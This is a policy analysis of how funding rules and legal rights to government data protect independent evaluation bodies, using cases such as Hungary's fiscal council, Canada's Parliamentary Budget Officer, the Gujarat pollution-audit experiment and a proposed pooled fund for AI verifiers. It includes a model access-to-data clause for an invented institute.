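Usually the body asks for money each year, the finance ministry settles a figure, parliament votes on it with the rest of the budget, and officials release the money in instalments. Georgiou (2022), in *How to fund official statistics production to support statistical principles and ethics*, argues that a statistics office comes under more pressure when less time passes between the political decision on money and the work it pays for, and when politicians and finance officials are more involved in the spending. A yearly vote leaves little time, and quarterly release leaves even less. Georgiou compares this to training a dog with small pieces of food, so that the dog connects each piece with the behaviour that earned it.

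Money in the budget is of little use if the body may not spend it. Suppose the hypothetical institute loses 10% of its staff each year and the ministry, citing a general limit on public employment, refuses to let it replace them. After two years it has 81 of its original 100 staff but still has its full budget of 12 million. Georgiou treats a lack of authority to use money as equivalent to a lack of money. Either can stop an unwelcome statistic or delay a revision. A short-staffed office may also have to borrow experts from the ministry, who then influence its decisions, or publish poor figures that critics can easily discredit.

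Few bodies have much protection against this. Caldera Sánchez, Garda and colleagues (2024), in *Independent fiscal institutions*, examined about 40 fiscal councils, nearly all in OECD countries. Only 14 per cent had multi-year funding guaranteed by law, 54 per cent had a guaranteed budget line of their own, and 41 per cent had full freedom to spend their budget on recruitment. According to *Independent fiscal institutions*, a presentation by an OECD official (Nicol, 2020), finance ministries often have a key role in approving the councils' funding. Even audit offices, which are older and better established, often report interference in their budgets.

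The threat of a budget cut can lead a director to soften a report or choose a safer topic, even if the government never makes the cut. The accounts will not show this, so figures on actual cuts understate the influence that a yearly budget gives a government.

### What a 20 per cent cut does

Suppose the invented institute publishes its critical report on the job-training scheme and the ministry cuts the institute's next budget by 20 per cent, or 2.4 million. The institute spends 8.4 million on pay for 100 staff, at 84,000 a post, and 3.6 million on rent, computing, surveys and data. Cutting everything evenly would remove 20 posts. But leases and data contracts often run for years, and if the whole cut falls on pay, the institute loses about 29 posts.

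Late notice makes the damage worse. If the ministry withholds the same 2.4 million halfway through the year, each post the institute closes saves only 42,000 before the year ends, so it would have to close 57 posts to balance its books, even if it paid no severance. A director who knows this will keep a reserve if the rules allow it, but many public bodies must return unspent money at the end of the year.

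### Hungary's fiscal council

Hungary's parliament cut its fiscal council's funding by much more than 20 per cent. It had passed the law creating the council in November 2008, when the country depended on a rescue programme from the International Monetary Fund and the EU. *Independent Fiscal Institutions* (Kopits, 2011), by the council's former chair, describes its short life. Parliament elected the three members unanimously to nine-year terms, longer than two parliaments, and could remove them only for cause. Public institutions had to supply data within two weeks of a request. But the council's funding depended on a yearly vote.

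In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won a two-thirds majority, and that autumn the government presented its 2011 budget. The council judged the medium-term projections grossly optimistic because they assumed that a new flat income tax would stimulate the economy far more than was likely. MTI's *Fiscal Council says 2011 budget lacks transparency* (2010) reports that the council also complained that the draft did not show in enough detail how the government had derived its main figures.

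A Fidesz member of parliament then proposed cutting the council's funding to a tiny fraction of its request. After protests at home and abroad, the government responded by proposing to disband the council's office. Parliament withdrew all the funding and dismissed the members in December 2010, according to The Orange Files' *The Budget Council*. The only figures come from a weak source, WordDisk's online encyclopaedia article *Fiscal council of Hungary*, which reports a cut from 835 million forints to 10 million, or about 1 per cent.

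The government's stated reason was to save money. The council's whole budget was about $4 million a year at the exchange rate in the encyclopaedia article. Kopits estimated that credible public finances could save Hungary more than 1 billion euros a year in interest if investors came to trust it as much as its neighbours. The budget saving was small by comparison, though nobody can say how much of that gain the council alone would have produced.

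From 2011 the council consisted of an unpaid, part-time chair, the governor of the central bank and the president of the State Audit Office. It had no staff and gave only a broad opinion on the yearly budget bill. László Domokos, who headed the audit office, presents the changes in *Credibility and Flexibility* as an improvement that brought stronger mandates and wider powers. Kopits, who had lost his post, and Domokos, who had gained a seat on the new council, both had a stake in the matter. But the loss of the staff is not in dispute, and without forecasters the council could no longer check the government's projections itself.

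A multi-year budget would have blocked the first proposal, to cut the funding by amendment. It would not have stopped a two-thirds majority from rewriting the law, as the government did within weeks. Kopits thinks only minimum standards of independence in EU law might have done so. He cites the central bank, whose governor survived attempts to remove him because they conflicted with the Maastricht Treaty and the European Central Bank objected. The funding rules discussed below are therefore most useful against a government that wants to punish a body quietly, and much less useful against one that has the votes to abolish the body and is willing to accept the criticism.

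Smaller conflicts are more common. Kopits reports that governments in Canada and Sweden responded to critical assessments by cutting their councils' budgets or threatening to do so. Both councils survived.

### Separate lines, direct requests and longer settlements

A separate budget line is the simplest remedy. When the invented institute's 12 million sits inside the ministry's general budget, an official can move part of it elsewhere without telling anyone outside. If the institute has its own line, the same cut appears in a public document. The National Academies recommend a separate appropriation for US statistical agencies for this reason. A separate line does not prevent a cut that the government is willing to defend.

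The law can also let the institute send its budget request straight to parliament. The ministry may comment on the figure but not change it. If the institute asks for 12.5 million and the ministry proposes 9.6 million, members of parliament see both numbers and can ask the minister to explain the gap. This helps most where the opposition chairs the budget committee or the governing parties disagree among themselves. In Hungary, parliament already controlled the money, and the governing majority used that power.

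Under a multi-year settlement, the institute's funding is not decided each year. If the statute grants it 12 million a year for five years, the ministry cannot take 2.4 million after the job-training report without reopening the law. But inflation reduces the value of a fixed sum. At 3 per cent a year, 12 million in the fifth year buys what 10.7 million bought in the first. The loss is 1.3 million in first-year money, the cost of 16 posts. Over the five years the losses total 3.4 million, more than the 2.4 million the ministry would have saved in the first year of the cut.

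Drafters can prevent this by indexing the grant, which means raising it each year in line with a published measure. The choice of measure matters because the institute spends 70 per cent of its money on pay. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year and public-sector wages by 4 per cent, a grant tied to prices still falls short by about 370,000 in the fifth year, the cost of nearly four posts. Raising the pay share of the grant in line with wages and the rest in line with prices would avoid the gap.

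Even an indexed settlement expires, and in its last year the institute has to negotiate the next one with the ministry it evaluates. A critical report could do the most harm to its funding at that point. Georgiou proposes deciding the budget more than one electoral term before it is spent. Parliament would approve a budget for six to eight years that begins five years later. A government in office in 2027 would set the budget for 2032 to 2038 and could not easily trade it for lenient treatment before the next election.

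This long delay has drawbacks, because nobody can predict in 2027 what an institute will need in 2038, and 11 years of 3 per cent inflation would cut the value of a fixed sum by 28 per cent. Georgiou would let the office shift money between years and draw on a trust fund that holds a surplus for emergencies. The fund's income would include a small share of an existing tax, such as 0.15 per cent of value added tax receipts, which rise with prices but also fall in a recession. A committee of users from parliament, government, business, unions, science and international bodies would release a lump sum each year. This weakens the plan, because it restores a yearly decision and gives the government a part in it.

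Some people object that elections should have consequences, and that a new government should not inherit its predecessor's spending plans. Georgiou replies that a government could still pass a law to start or stop a particular statistic, and would have to take responsibility for it in public, but could no longer stop the statistic by underfunding the office. This answers the objection for a statistics office with a settled list of products, but is less convincing for an evaluation institute, where voters may reasonably want to spend less on studying one policy and more on another.

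### Endowments and levies

An endowment gives a body its money in advance. England's Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that tests teaching methods in schools, started in 2011 with 125 million pounds from the Department for Education, to invest and spend over about 15 years. No minister has to approve its budget each year, but the funder must pay a large sum at the start. If investments earn 3 per cent above inflation, the invented institute would need 400 million to spend 12 million a year for ever, or about 143 million to do so for 15 years. An endowment that is spent down also runs out, and the foundation needed new government money, announced in 2022, to continue far beyond its original term.

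A levy, a compulsory charge that the law sets aside for one purpose, spreads the cost over time. In the United States, the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which compares medical treatments, draws on a trust fund. Health insurers and employers with their own health plans pay a fee into the fund, recently $2.66 to $2.79 for each insured person, and the Treasury adds transfers that Congress fixes ten years ahead. Georgiou cites the institute as proof that such arrangements are possible. It committed about $2 billion to research from 2010 to 2017, and Congress renewed the scheme in 2019.

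A levy on spending under the policy an institute evaluates gives the institute a financial stake in that policy's survival. The invented institute could raise its 12 million from a 0.6 per cent charge on 2 billion of job-training contracts, but if parliament halved the scheme because of the institute's report, the institute's income would halve too. A levy on something it does not evaluate, such as payroll, avoids this conflict.

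### When the evaluated party picks and pays

Companies also pay for evaluations of their own products, accounts and emissions. The conflict of interest is often stronger in these cases, because the company also chooses the evaluator.

Credit ratings are the best-known case of evaluators being paid by those whose products they evaluate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities they sold. A bank that failed to get the top grade, AAA, from one agency could go to another, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) recount in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Investors relied on the grades, and many securities backed by risky mortgages were rated AAA. When the housing market collapsed, these securities lost their value.

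*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises two studies that give more direct evidence. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one credit rating agency and found that the internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. Strobl and Xia compared an agency that issuers paid with one that investors paid. Their ratings of the same companies differed most where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

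Letting clients choose their evaluator distorts the results even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose three testers each have a 20 per cent chance of passing an unsafe product by mistake. If their errors are independent, a company that can try all three and publish the best result has a 49 per cent chance of a false pass, compared with 20 per cent for a company that is assigned one tester. A ban on bribes or a code of ethics would not change the 49 per cent figure.

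### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the plant hired and paid. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to carry out properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. This happened despite rules that looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and the regulator could disqualify firms that submitted false reports.

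The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. The researchers kept the old system for 240 of them and changed four things for the other 233:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random, and the plants had to accept them.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
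3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The old system produced many false reports. In the control group, auditors reported 7 per cent of readings for particulate matter, a major air pollutant, as above the legal limit, while repeat measurements found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, against 19 per cent of the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed compliance.

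Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement in reporting did not come merely from hiring better firms.

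Some false reporting continued in the treatment group, where 39 per cent of particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the repeat measurements. The researchers introduced the first three changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed, although other evidence in their data suggests that pay for accuracy helped. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because random assignment fails if the fee does not cover the work, and higher pay without checks leaves room for side payments.

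Two conditions in Gujarat may be hard to find elsewhere. First, the regulator punished serious violations. In the year before the study it had cut off water or electricity at about one plant in ten, so plants had a reason to care about an honest report. Second, the colleges could repeat a measurement with the same equipment at the same outlet. Nobody can check an evaluation of job training that way in two weeks, and a second team might reach a different result for legitimate reasons. Paying evaluators for agreeing with the second team could then reward caution instead of accuracy.

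### Four ways to take industry money

Kalkar and colleagues compare several existing arrangements in which companies pay but have less control over the outcome. The table shows four of them.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who controls the work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of listed companies | Listed companies and broker-dealers, through a compulsory yearly fee | The board | A government agency approves the budget and the fee every year |
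| Skilled-person reviews, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority can order at a financial firm | The firm under review | The authority or the firm appoints the reviewer | A firm that appoints its own reviewer still has some influence |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies the effects of air pollution | The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry | Separate research and review committees | Depends on continued support from both funders |
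| Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Meta's platforms | Meta, through a trust whose money it cannot take back | Board members, whose contracts the company cannot end alone | Depends on Meta to add money |

The accounting board's income is more secure than that of Meta's trust because companies are legally required to pay it. Congress created the board in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, and a company that refuses to pay faces legal action. Meta's trust began with $130 million over six years, or about $22 million a year, and has since needed more money from the company. No one can end an Oversight Board member's contract without the consent of the trustees, who serve fixed terms. This protects members from dismissal over a particular ruling, but it does not oblige Meta to keep funding the Oversight Board.

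The accounting board's fee solves only part of the problem. It pays for inspections of auditors, but each company still hires and pays the firm that audits its accounts. The United States therefore adopted repeat checks like those in Gujarat, but not independent assignment of auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, testified in favor of requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the rule.

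In a skilled-person review, the regulator decides whether a review is needed, so a firm cannot avoid scrutiny by not commissioning one. If the firm appoints the reviewer, though, the reviewer may still hope for future business from it. The Health Effects Institute has two funders whose interests often conflict, since one regulates the other. Each has reason to object if results seem to favour the other, and separate committees choose and judge the research. This arrangement suits research on a shared question better than a test of one company's product.

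### A pooled fund for AI verifiers

Kalkar and colleagues apply these lessons to licensed verifiers, which are private organisations that a public authority approves to assess AI systems. Several US states have begun to regulate such verifiers. At present, AI companies mostly choose and pay their own outside evaluators. Their proposal would instead require companies to pay into a common fund, with fees scaled to the expected work. An oversight body would decide which verifiers qualify. A fund administrator with its own governing board would collect the fees, assign verifiers to companies and pay them. Neither companies nor verifiers would help govern the fund.

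The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

- **Core verification** pays for the evaluations themselves.
- **A protected reserve** pays for repeat tests, investigations of incidents and second opinions. Neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto this work.
- **Shared methods and new entrants** covers training, reusable test methods and grants that help new verifiers to start.
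- **Public reporting** pays for the publication of combined findings.
- **Administration and oversight** covers the register of verifiers, security, financial audits and appeals.

Verifiers would submit a plan and a price for each job. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would check their competence and conflicts of interest before comparing costs. If several qualified, the committee could rotate the work among them or hold a competition. A company could object to a verifier over a documented conflict or a lack of expertise, but could not choose its own. Payment would depend on completing stages of work, such as delivering the evidence, and not on whether the system passed or how many faults the verifier found.

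The plan shares the main features of the Gujarat reform, with money from a common pool, assignment by a third party and a reserve for repeat checks. But a committee selects verifiers on merit, where Gujarat used a lottery. The committee can match a cybersecurity specialist to a cybersecurity risk, but someone may try to influence its choices. The reserve also pays for repeat checks only when documented risks justify them, whereas Gujarat repeated a fixed 20 per cent of measurements. Adding a small random share of repeat tests would be sensible. No jurisdiction has tried the full design, and Kalkar and her co-authors work for organisations active in AI evaluation, a field that would gain from such a fund.

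### Could a government capture the fund?

These rules deal mainly with pressure from companies. Kalkar and colleagues say that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones, and leave them to further research. But governments also have interests in AI systems, because they buy them, use them in defence and policing, and may want a national company to succeed.

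A government could influence the fund through the "publicly accountable body" that would approve its budget and fees. Kalkar and colleagues model this body on the SEC, which must approve the accounting board's budget and fee every year. In January 2026 the SEC (2026) approved a budget of $362.1 million, 9.4 per cent less than the year before, and cut the fee by 18.4 per cent to $306 million. The chair's pay fell by 52 per cent and other members' by 42 per cent. The board expected to have 817 staff at the end of the year, down from 864, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*.

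Eight days after the budget decision, the SEC (2026) announced a new chair and three new members for the five-member board. One of them, Mark Calabria, was then chief statistician at the White House budget office. Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that in August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. According to Umesh (2026) in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, the board has approved a 2027 budget of $350 million, about 12 per cent below that of 2025, and this budget also needs the SEC's consent.

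The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, defended the smaller budget, arguing that the fee works like a tax on companies and that the board needs a check on its considerable power over audit firms. Thomson Reuters did not consider the 9.4 per cent reduction a major cut. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* describes replacing the board when the administration changes as "nothing new". These accounts do not suggest that the SEC tried to change the result of an inspection, but they do show that a compulsory fee on industry leaves a body open to government control if officials approve the amount each year and choose the people who spend it.

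The AI fund would have other weak points. Its administrator would operate under the oversight body, which could be part of a government agency. That agency could withdraw a verifier's licence after an unwelcome finding and present the decision as quality control. It might also influence who sits on the committee that assigns the work, or delay payments by disputing whether a verifier had followed its approved plan.

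Drafters can close some of these routes. They can fix the fee formula in the statute for several years, and let the previous year's budget continue, adjusted for inflation, whenever the approving body fails to decide. With 3 per cent inflation, a refusal to sign would then leave a fund the size of the invented institute's with 12.36 million instead of nothing. The statute could also require the approving body to accept or reject the whole budget and publish its reasons, so that it cannot strike out one evaluation. Different institutions could appoint the committee's members for staggered terms, and a verifier that loses its licence could appeal to a court while it finishes work already under way. A legislature could still repeal these protections, but officials could no longer do the same damage through a routine yearly approval.

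## Giving the body a legal right to government data

An evaluation body with a protected director and a guaranteed budget can still fail if ministries withhold their data. To find out whether the job-training scheme helps people into work, the invented institute needs the employment records of trainees and of similar people who did not take part. Without them, it could survey 4,000 people at, say, 150 each, but that would use 600,000 of its 12 million, and people who had found jobs might be more willing to reply. In *Access to information for Independent Fiscal Institutions (IFIs)*, a briefing for the OECD's network of fiscal councils, Honeysett (2020) describes how Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer, lacking the data it needed, once estimated the cost of a military mission from the costs of other coalition countries. Honeysett warns that the public may attribute such an estimate to the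 body and overlook the caveats.

Ministries are more likely to send data late or in too little detail than to refuse outright. In 2018, 55 per cent of EU fiscal councils reported problems with administrative or statistical data on central government, down from 69 per cent the year before. But audit offices report full access less often than they used to.

### Statute, agreement and custom

Some bodies get their data by custom alone. This works only as long as both sides want it to, because a ministry that stops cooperating breaks no rule. The Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis has had wide access for more than 70 years without a formal arrangement with the government, and it fears that a written list would narrow what it receives. Austria's parliamentary budget office also relies on custom, but government officials are reluctant to put information in writing. If they refuse,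 the office can invite parliament's budget committee to write to the government, or ask members of parliament to put questions to it, which is slow.

A written agreement lets the evaluation body and the ministry settle which files the ministry will send, when and in what format. They can change it without going through parliament. The US Congressional Budget Office has more than 65 such agreements with federal agencies and private organisations. Agreements are weakest in serious disputes, because there is usually no neutral party to resolve them. At the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, unresolved disputes go to its own chair and the most senior officials of the departments concerned.

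When the body has a statutory right to data, a ministry that withholds it is breaking the law and must defend itself in public or in court. But a vague right gives the body little leverage. Budget researchers at Israel's parliament have had a legal right to seek government information since 2010 and rarely use it, partly because the law does not specify what officials must provide. The OECD principles therefore recommend guaranteeing access in legislation and reinforcing it with agreements where necessary.

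### Canada's dispute over spending cuts

Canada's parliament created the post of Parliamentary Budget Officer in 2006. The law entitled the Officer to "free and timely access to any financial or economic data" that departments held and that the Officer's mandate required. It did not specify what the Officer could do if a department refused.

The 2012 budget planned savings of $5.2 billion and 19,200 job cuts. On 12 April 2012 Kevin Page, the first Officer, asked the affected departments and agencies for details so he could judge whether the savings were realistic. Barkel (2012), in *Monitoring the Budget 2012 Expenditure Review*, counted eight replies by early May, covering 0.6 per cent of the savings. The head of the civil service then answered for all departments with a summary, citing the government's obligations to its employees under collective agreements.

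In June the Parliamentary Budget Officer (2012) obtained a legal opinion that none of the act's exceptions applied to the request. By then 18 of 82 organisations had complied. In September, according to HuffPost Canada's *Public Service Cuts* (2012), the government changed its reason for withholding the details, now arguing that they fell outside Page's mandate.

Thomas Mulcair, the leader of the opposition, had asked Page to analyse the cuts, and in November Page asked the Federal Court whether his mandate allowed it. The Speakers of both houses argued that the courts could not decide a matter internal to parliament. In the Federal Court's *Reasons for Judgment and Judgment* (2013), Justice Sean Harrington rejected this argument. He reasoned that the Officer was seeking information from the executive, and that a majority that disliked the Officer's powers would have to change the statute.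 Until then, "Parliament has no right to ignore its own legislation". But he dismissed the case because Page had never requested the data on Mulcair's behalf, so no department had refused to provide it.

Harrington also had to deal with a 1989 Supreme Court decision against Canada's Auditor General, who had sought papers on a purchase by the state oil company. The Auditor General's statute gave him a right to information and let him report refusals to the House of Commons. The Supreme Court considered that report an adequate remedy and would not order disclosure. Harrington distinguished the two cases partly because the Budget Officer's statute named no such remedy, an omission that left the Officer with better access to the courts than the Auditor General had.

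Page's successors did not get the data quickly either. Most departments were still refusing to release it in July 2013, according to a press story reposted by the blog Democracy Gone Astray (2013), and the office turned to ordinary freedom-of-information requests. It received the data only after a change of government, more than three years after the first request. Scott Brison, a minister in the new government, enclosed the data with his *Letter to Parliamentary Budget Officer regarding Budget 2012* and acknowledged that his predecessors had not disclosed it.

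### The 2017 law and the second refusal

Parliament rewrote the Officer's powers in 2017. Under the current *Parliament of Canada Act* (Government of Canada, 1985), the right covers "any information" a department controls and extends to state-owned companies. An official who refuses a request must justify the refusal in writing, and the Officer can notify the Speakers or a parliamentary committee. The new text is narrower in one respect, because it drops a 2006 provision that let the Officer have financial data from confidential cabinet papers if the same data also appeared in another record.

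A new spending review soon led to a similar dispute, described in the Parliamentary Budget Officer's *PBO information requests regarding Planned Reductions under the 2025 Comprehensive Expenditure Review* (2026). On 5 November 2025 the Officer asked five organisations for their planned savings, job cuts and effects on services. Five days later the Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees government spending, replied that the organisations would provide the data only after parliament had approved the review. It argued that early disclosure could damage employees' trust and relations with the unions. On 13 November the Officer wrote to the Speakers.

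An opposition member asked the Speaker of the House of Commons to find that the government had breached the House's rights. In a ruling of 25 November, reproduced by openparliament.ca (2025), the Speaker agreed that the Officer had a clear right to the data. However, he found that parliament had created the new procedure partly to avoid court action, and that it was up to the House itself to demand the papers, which it had not yet done. A Commons committee then requested the data by 16 December, and the organisations delivered them that day.

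Forty-one days is much shorter than more than three years, but the remedy depended on a vote of politicians at a time when the governing party had no majority in the House. Harrington thought the Officer's powers mattered most under a majority government with strong party discipline, and such a government could vote the request down. If the courts follow the 1989 decision, they may also treat the new procedure as an adequate remedy and refuse to hear the Officer, which would make the right harder to enforce even though Parliament had widened it.

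The Officer later extended the request to all 83 organisations in the review. All of them replied, and together they reported 13,169 job cuts by 2029–30, according to a second note by the Parliamentary Budget Officer (2026). But some did not disclose their job cuts, and these organisations accounted for more than 10 per cent of the planned savings. In May the new Officer, Annette Ryan, complained that key details were still missing (Gowling, 2026).

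The OECD published the first outside review of the office in February 2026. It found that the 2017 law had improved access, but that restrictions on tax microdata (records of individual taxpayers) and a reliance on informal arrangements still hampered the office. It recommended a legal right to tax microdata and standing agreements with departments. In 2012 a senator asked the Officer to estimate how much tax Canada loses through tax havens. In October 2025 the interim Officer told parliament, according to openparliament.ca, that an accurate estimate still required confidential data that only the tax agency could see. The act prevents the office from getting this data because it excludes information that certain other statutes protect, including the Income Tax Act.

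### Spain, Portugal and Slovakia

Spain's fiscal council, AIReF, has a right to information under a 2013 law. The finance ministry then defined that right more narrowly in secondary legislation, which it could write itself. In May 2016 AIReF sued the central government, arguing that two of these texts violated the 2013 law. The ministry repealed part of one of them, and access improved. AIReF could also ask regional governments for data, and they always complied.

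Portuguese law requires all public bodies to give the Public Finance Council the information it needs. When the labour ministry withheld social security data, the council announced on its website what was missing and who had failed to provide it. The ministry then released some of the data. The council could also have complained formally to the head of the audit court, the governor of the central bank, parliament and the president, but it has not done so.

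Slovakia's Council for Budget Responsibility has a statutory right to data and contracts with the institutions that supply it, but the contracts set no deadlines. The council had no agreement with the Statistical Office on public finance data, and the office declared some of that data confidential. The OECD recommended that the two reach an agreement.

Honeysett, the source for all three cases, interviewed staff of the fiscal councils but not of the ministries, so ministry officials might explain the delays differently. Still, AIReF was the only one of the three to go to court and the only one to remove a rule that obstructed it.

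### A model access clause

Drafters could include the following clause in the invented institute's statute. Its wording is also invented, but most of it responds to a problem in one of these countries.

1. **Holders.** Ministries, public agencies, state-owned companies and contractors that run public programmes must give the institute the information it requests.
2. **Data.** The right covers all information that the institute determines to be necessary for its tasks, including individual records, methods, assumptions and models.
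3. **Form.** The holder supplies the data in the detail and file format requested, as far as it has them, and explains how it collected them.
4. **Deadline.** The holder answers within ten working days. Silence counts as a refusal.
5. **Cost.** The holder charges nothing for data it already has.
6. **Exceptions.** The holder may withhold only legal advice, cabinet papers whose data appear in no other record, and secrets that would endanger national security even if only cleared staff saw them. Where other laws protect personal or tax data, the holder provides them through a secure research room.
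7. **Disputes.** A refusal must name the exception and offer the closest safe alternative. The institute may appeal to an administrative court, which inspects the data and rules within 20 working days.
8. **Sanction.** A holder that loses must deliver within five working days. The court may fine it for each further day, and the institute publishes the refusal with the name of the official responsible.

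Canada's right covers information "required for the performance" of the Officer's mandate, which let the government dispute what the mandate covered. Under the American statute, the director of the Congressional Budget Office determines what information is necessary, and the model clause copies this. The court can reject unreasonable requests, and the institute has to read whatever it asks for, so both limit the excessive requests that ministries may object to.

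The right should cover contractors because a company that runs training courses may hold the only attendance records. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives researchers a comparable right to data from large online platforms. American drafters could instead require agencies to write a duty to share data into their contracts, since a direct power over companies could weaken the case for protecting the institute's head from dismissal.

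The OECD asks for "full access to all relevant information in a timely manner", but a short deadline achieves little without the elements described later. In the Australian state of Victoria, public bodies without a standing agreement have three business days to answer the Parliamentary Budget Officer or decline in writing. Victoria's office received only 43 per cent of answers on time, while the federal office received more than 95 per cent on time or early.

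Free access also prevents a ministry from blocking a request by charging a high price. The institute would still have to pay for any new data a ministry has to collect, which discourages careless requests.

The clause goes further than the OECD principles on exceptions, because it treats tax and privacy laws as reasons to handle data carefully, not to refuse access. It also sets out the exceptions in the statute, so that a ministry could not add to them by order, as Spain's finance ministry tried to do.

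The fine is the weakest part of the sanction, because it moves public money from one account to another. Officials may care more about being named in a published refusal. A body can also give ministers a reason to send information on time. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility leaves any policy costing that arrives after the Friday before the budget out of its forecast, and states publicly that it has done so. But this works only when ministers want the body's assessment, and a minister who expects a bad evaluation of a training scheme does not.

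### Sharing personal and secret data safely

The hypothetical institute does not need to know who the trainees are. The data holder can delete names and addresses and replace each identity number with a code. If the training and employment records use the same code for each person, the institute can still link them. Even without names, an unusual combination of age, occupation and village may identify someone. An older Policy Options article on Canadian tax records describes attempts to blur such details before publication and calls their effectiveness uncertain.

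A secure research room reduces the remaining risk. Researchers work in the room or over a controlled connection, and cannot copy the records. Alternatively, staff at the agency that holds the records can run the analysis and return the results. Canadian researchers have used both methods with tax records.

Someone must then check the results before they leave the room. A common rule blocks any figure based on fewer than, say, ten people, but two permitted figures can together reveal one person's data. Suppose one table shows that 11 trainees in a village earned 275,000 in total, and another shows that the ten aged under 60 earned 248,000. Subtracting the second total from the first shows that the only trainee aged 60 or over earned 27,000. The checker therefore has to compare each new table with those already released.

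Secret data on defence or policing call for vetted staff as well as secure rooms, and the OECD mentions security clearance as one possible safeguard. The institute also needs legal duties to protect the data it receives. The US Congressional Budget Office must protect data as strictly as the agency that supplied them, and outsiders cannot obtain them from the office through freedom-of-information requests. Agencies can therefore share records without worrying that the office will have to release them. Statistical offices also worry that people may stop answering surveys if they think other officials will see their replies. These offices can reasonably insist that the institute use the data only for statistics and report only aggregated results.

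Honeysett points out that a ministry that hosts the secure room for its own evaluation can see which analyses the evaluators run and work out what question they are asking. It could then prepare its defence or dispute the method before the report exists. The national statistics office would be a better host for the invented institute.

### Real confidentiality and pretexts

Confidentiality justifies refusing a request when disclosure to the evaluation body would cause harm even in the safest available form, as with a list of undercover officers. Few evaluations need data of that kind, so a data holder with an honest objection will usually offer the data in a different form or at a later date. A holder who refuses every safe alternative deserves suspicion.

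Another warning sign is a government changing its reason for withholding data. In 2012 the Canadian government first cited its obligations to employees and then the limits of the Officer's mandate. Meanwhile, some public bodies sent their figures, including the Privacy Commissioner and the Auditor General, who were unlikely to be careless about confidentiality. This evidence is not conclusive, because the organisations that answered first were small and had few job cuts to announce. In 2025 the government had a more plausible concern, that employees should not learn about job cuts from a published report. Because the Officer was willing to keep the five organisations' data confidential until they had notified their employees, this concern could justify delaying publication but not withholding the data from the Officer.

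If an agency releases data under pressure, the law was probably not what had stopped it. A Canadian senator claimed in an exchange published by the Liberal Senate Forum that the tax agency released information after five years only because the Parliamentary Budget Officer threatened to sue and the senator introduced a bill. But the senator was a party to the dispute, and the agency may have found a lawful way to share part of the data. rdnewsNOW's *PBO says it cannot fully measure cost of tax avoidance* (2019) reports that the agency provided only aggregate figures.

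To make these signs easier to see, the body should log each request's date, the data requested, the deadline, the reason for any refusal, any alternative offered and the outcome. *2025–26 Report on the Activities of the Office* (Perreault, 2026) gives the Canadian office's figures since 2009. The share of requests that received a full response fell from 79 per cent in 2011–12 to 36 per cent in 2012–13, the year of the first dispute. It reached 95 per cent in 2023–24 and fell to 70 per cent in 2025–26.

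These totals are only a first warning. The latest fall probably reflects the spending review, since the office made 102 requests that year and the review alone involved 83 organisations. Of the 30 requests without a full response, 15 received a partial answer, 8 received none, and 7 concerned information that was unavailable or that the holder could not disclose. Comparing one ministry's responses on different topics is more informative. If the ministry answered 19 of the invented institute's 20 requests for employment records on time, but only one of six when the same records concerned the training scheme, privacy could not explain the difference, because the records are equally personal in both cases.

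### One request, from letter to ruling

On 6 September 2027 the invented institute asks the ministry for data on the monthly employment and earnings of 8,000 trainees and 8,000 similar jobseekers from 2022 to 2025. In its letter, the institute cites the statute, lists the variables and encloses a template, much as the Canadian office did in 2025. Parliament will vote on the scheme's future on 9 December, and the institute needs five weeks to analyse the data.

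Under the model clause, the ministry must answer by 20 September. That day it refuses, citing data protection, and offers regional averages instead. The institute appeals on 22 September. On 20 October the court rules that data protection is not a listed exception and orders the ministry to provide the coded records through the statistics office's secure room. The ministry delivers them on 27 October, and the institute publishes its report on 1 December, eight days before the vote. The 20-day limit on the court is essential. Page's case took five months from application to judgment, and at that pace the invented institute would get its ruling in late February, after the vote.

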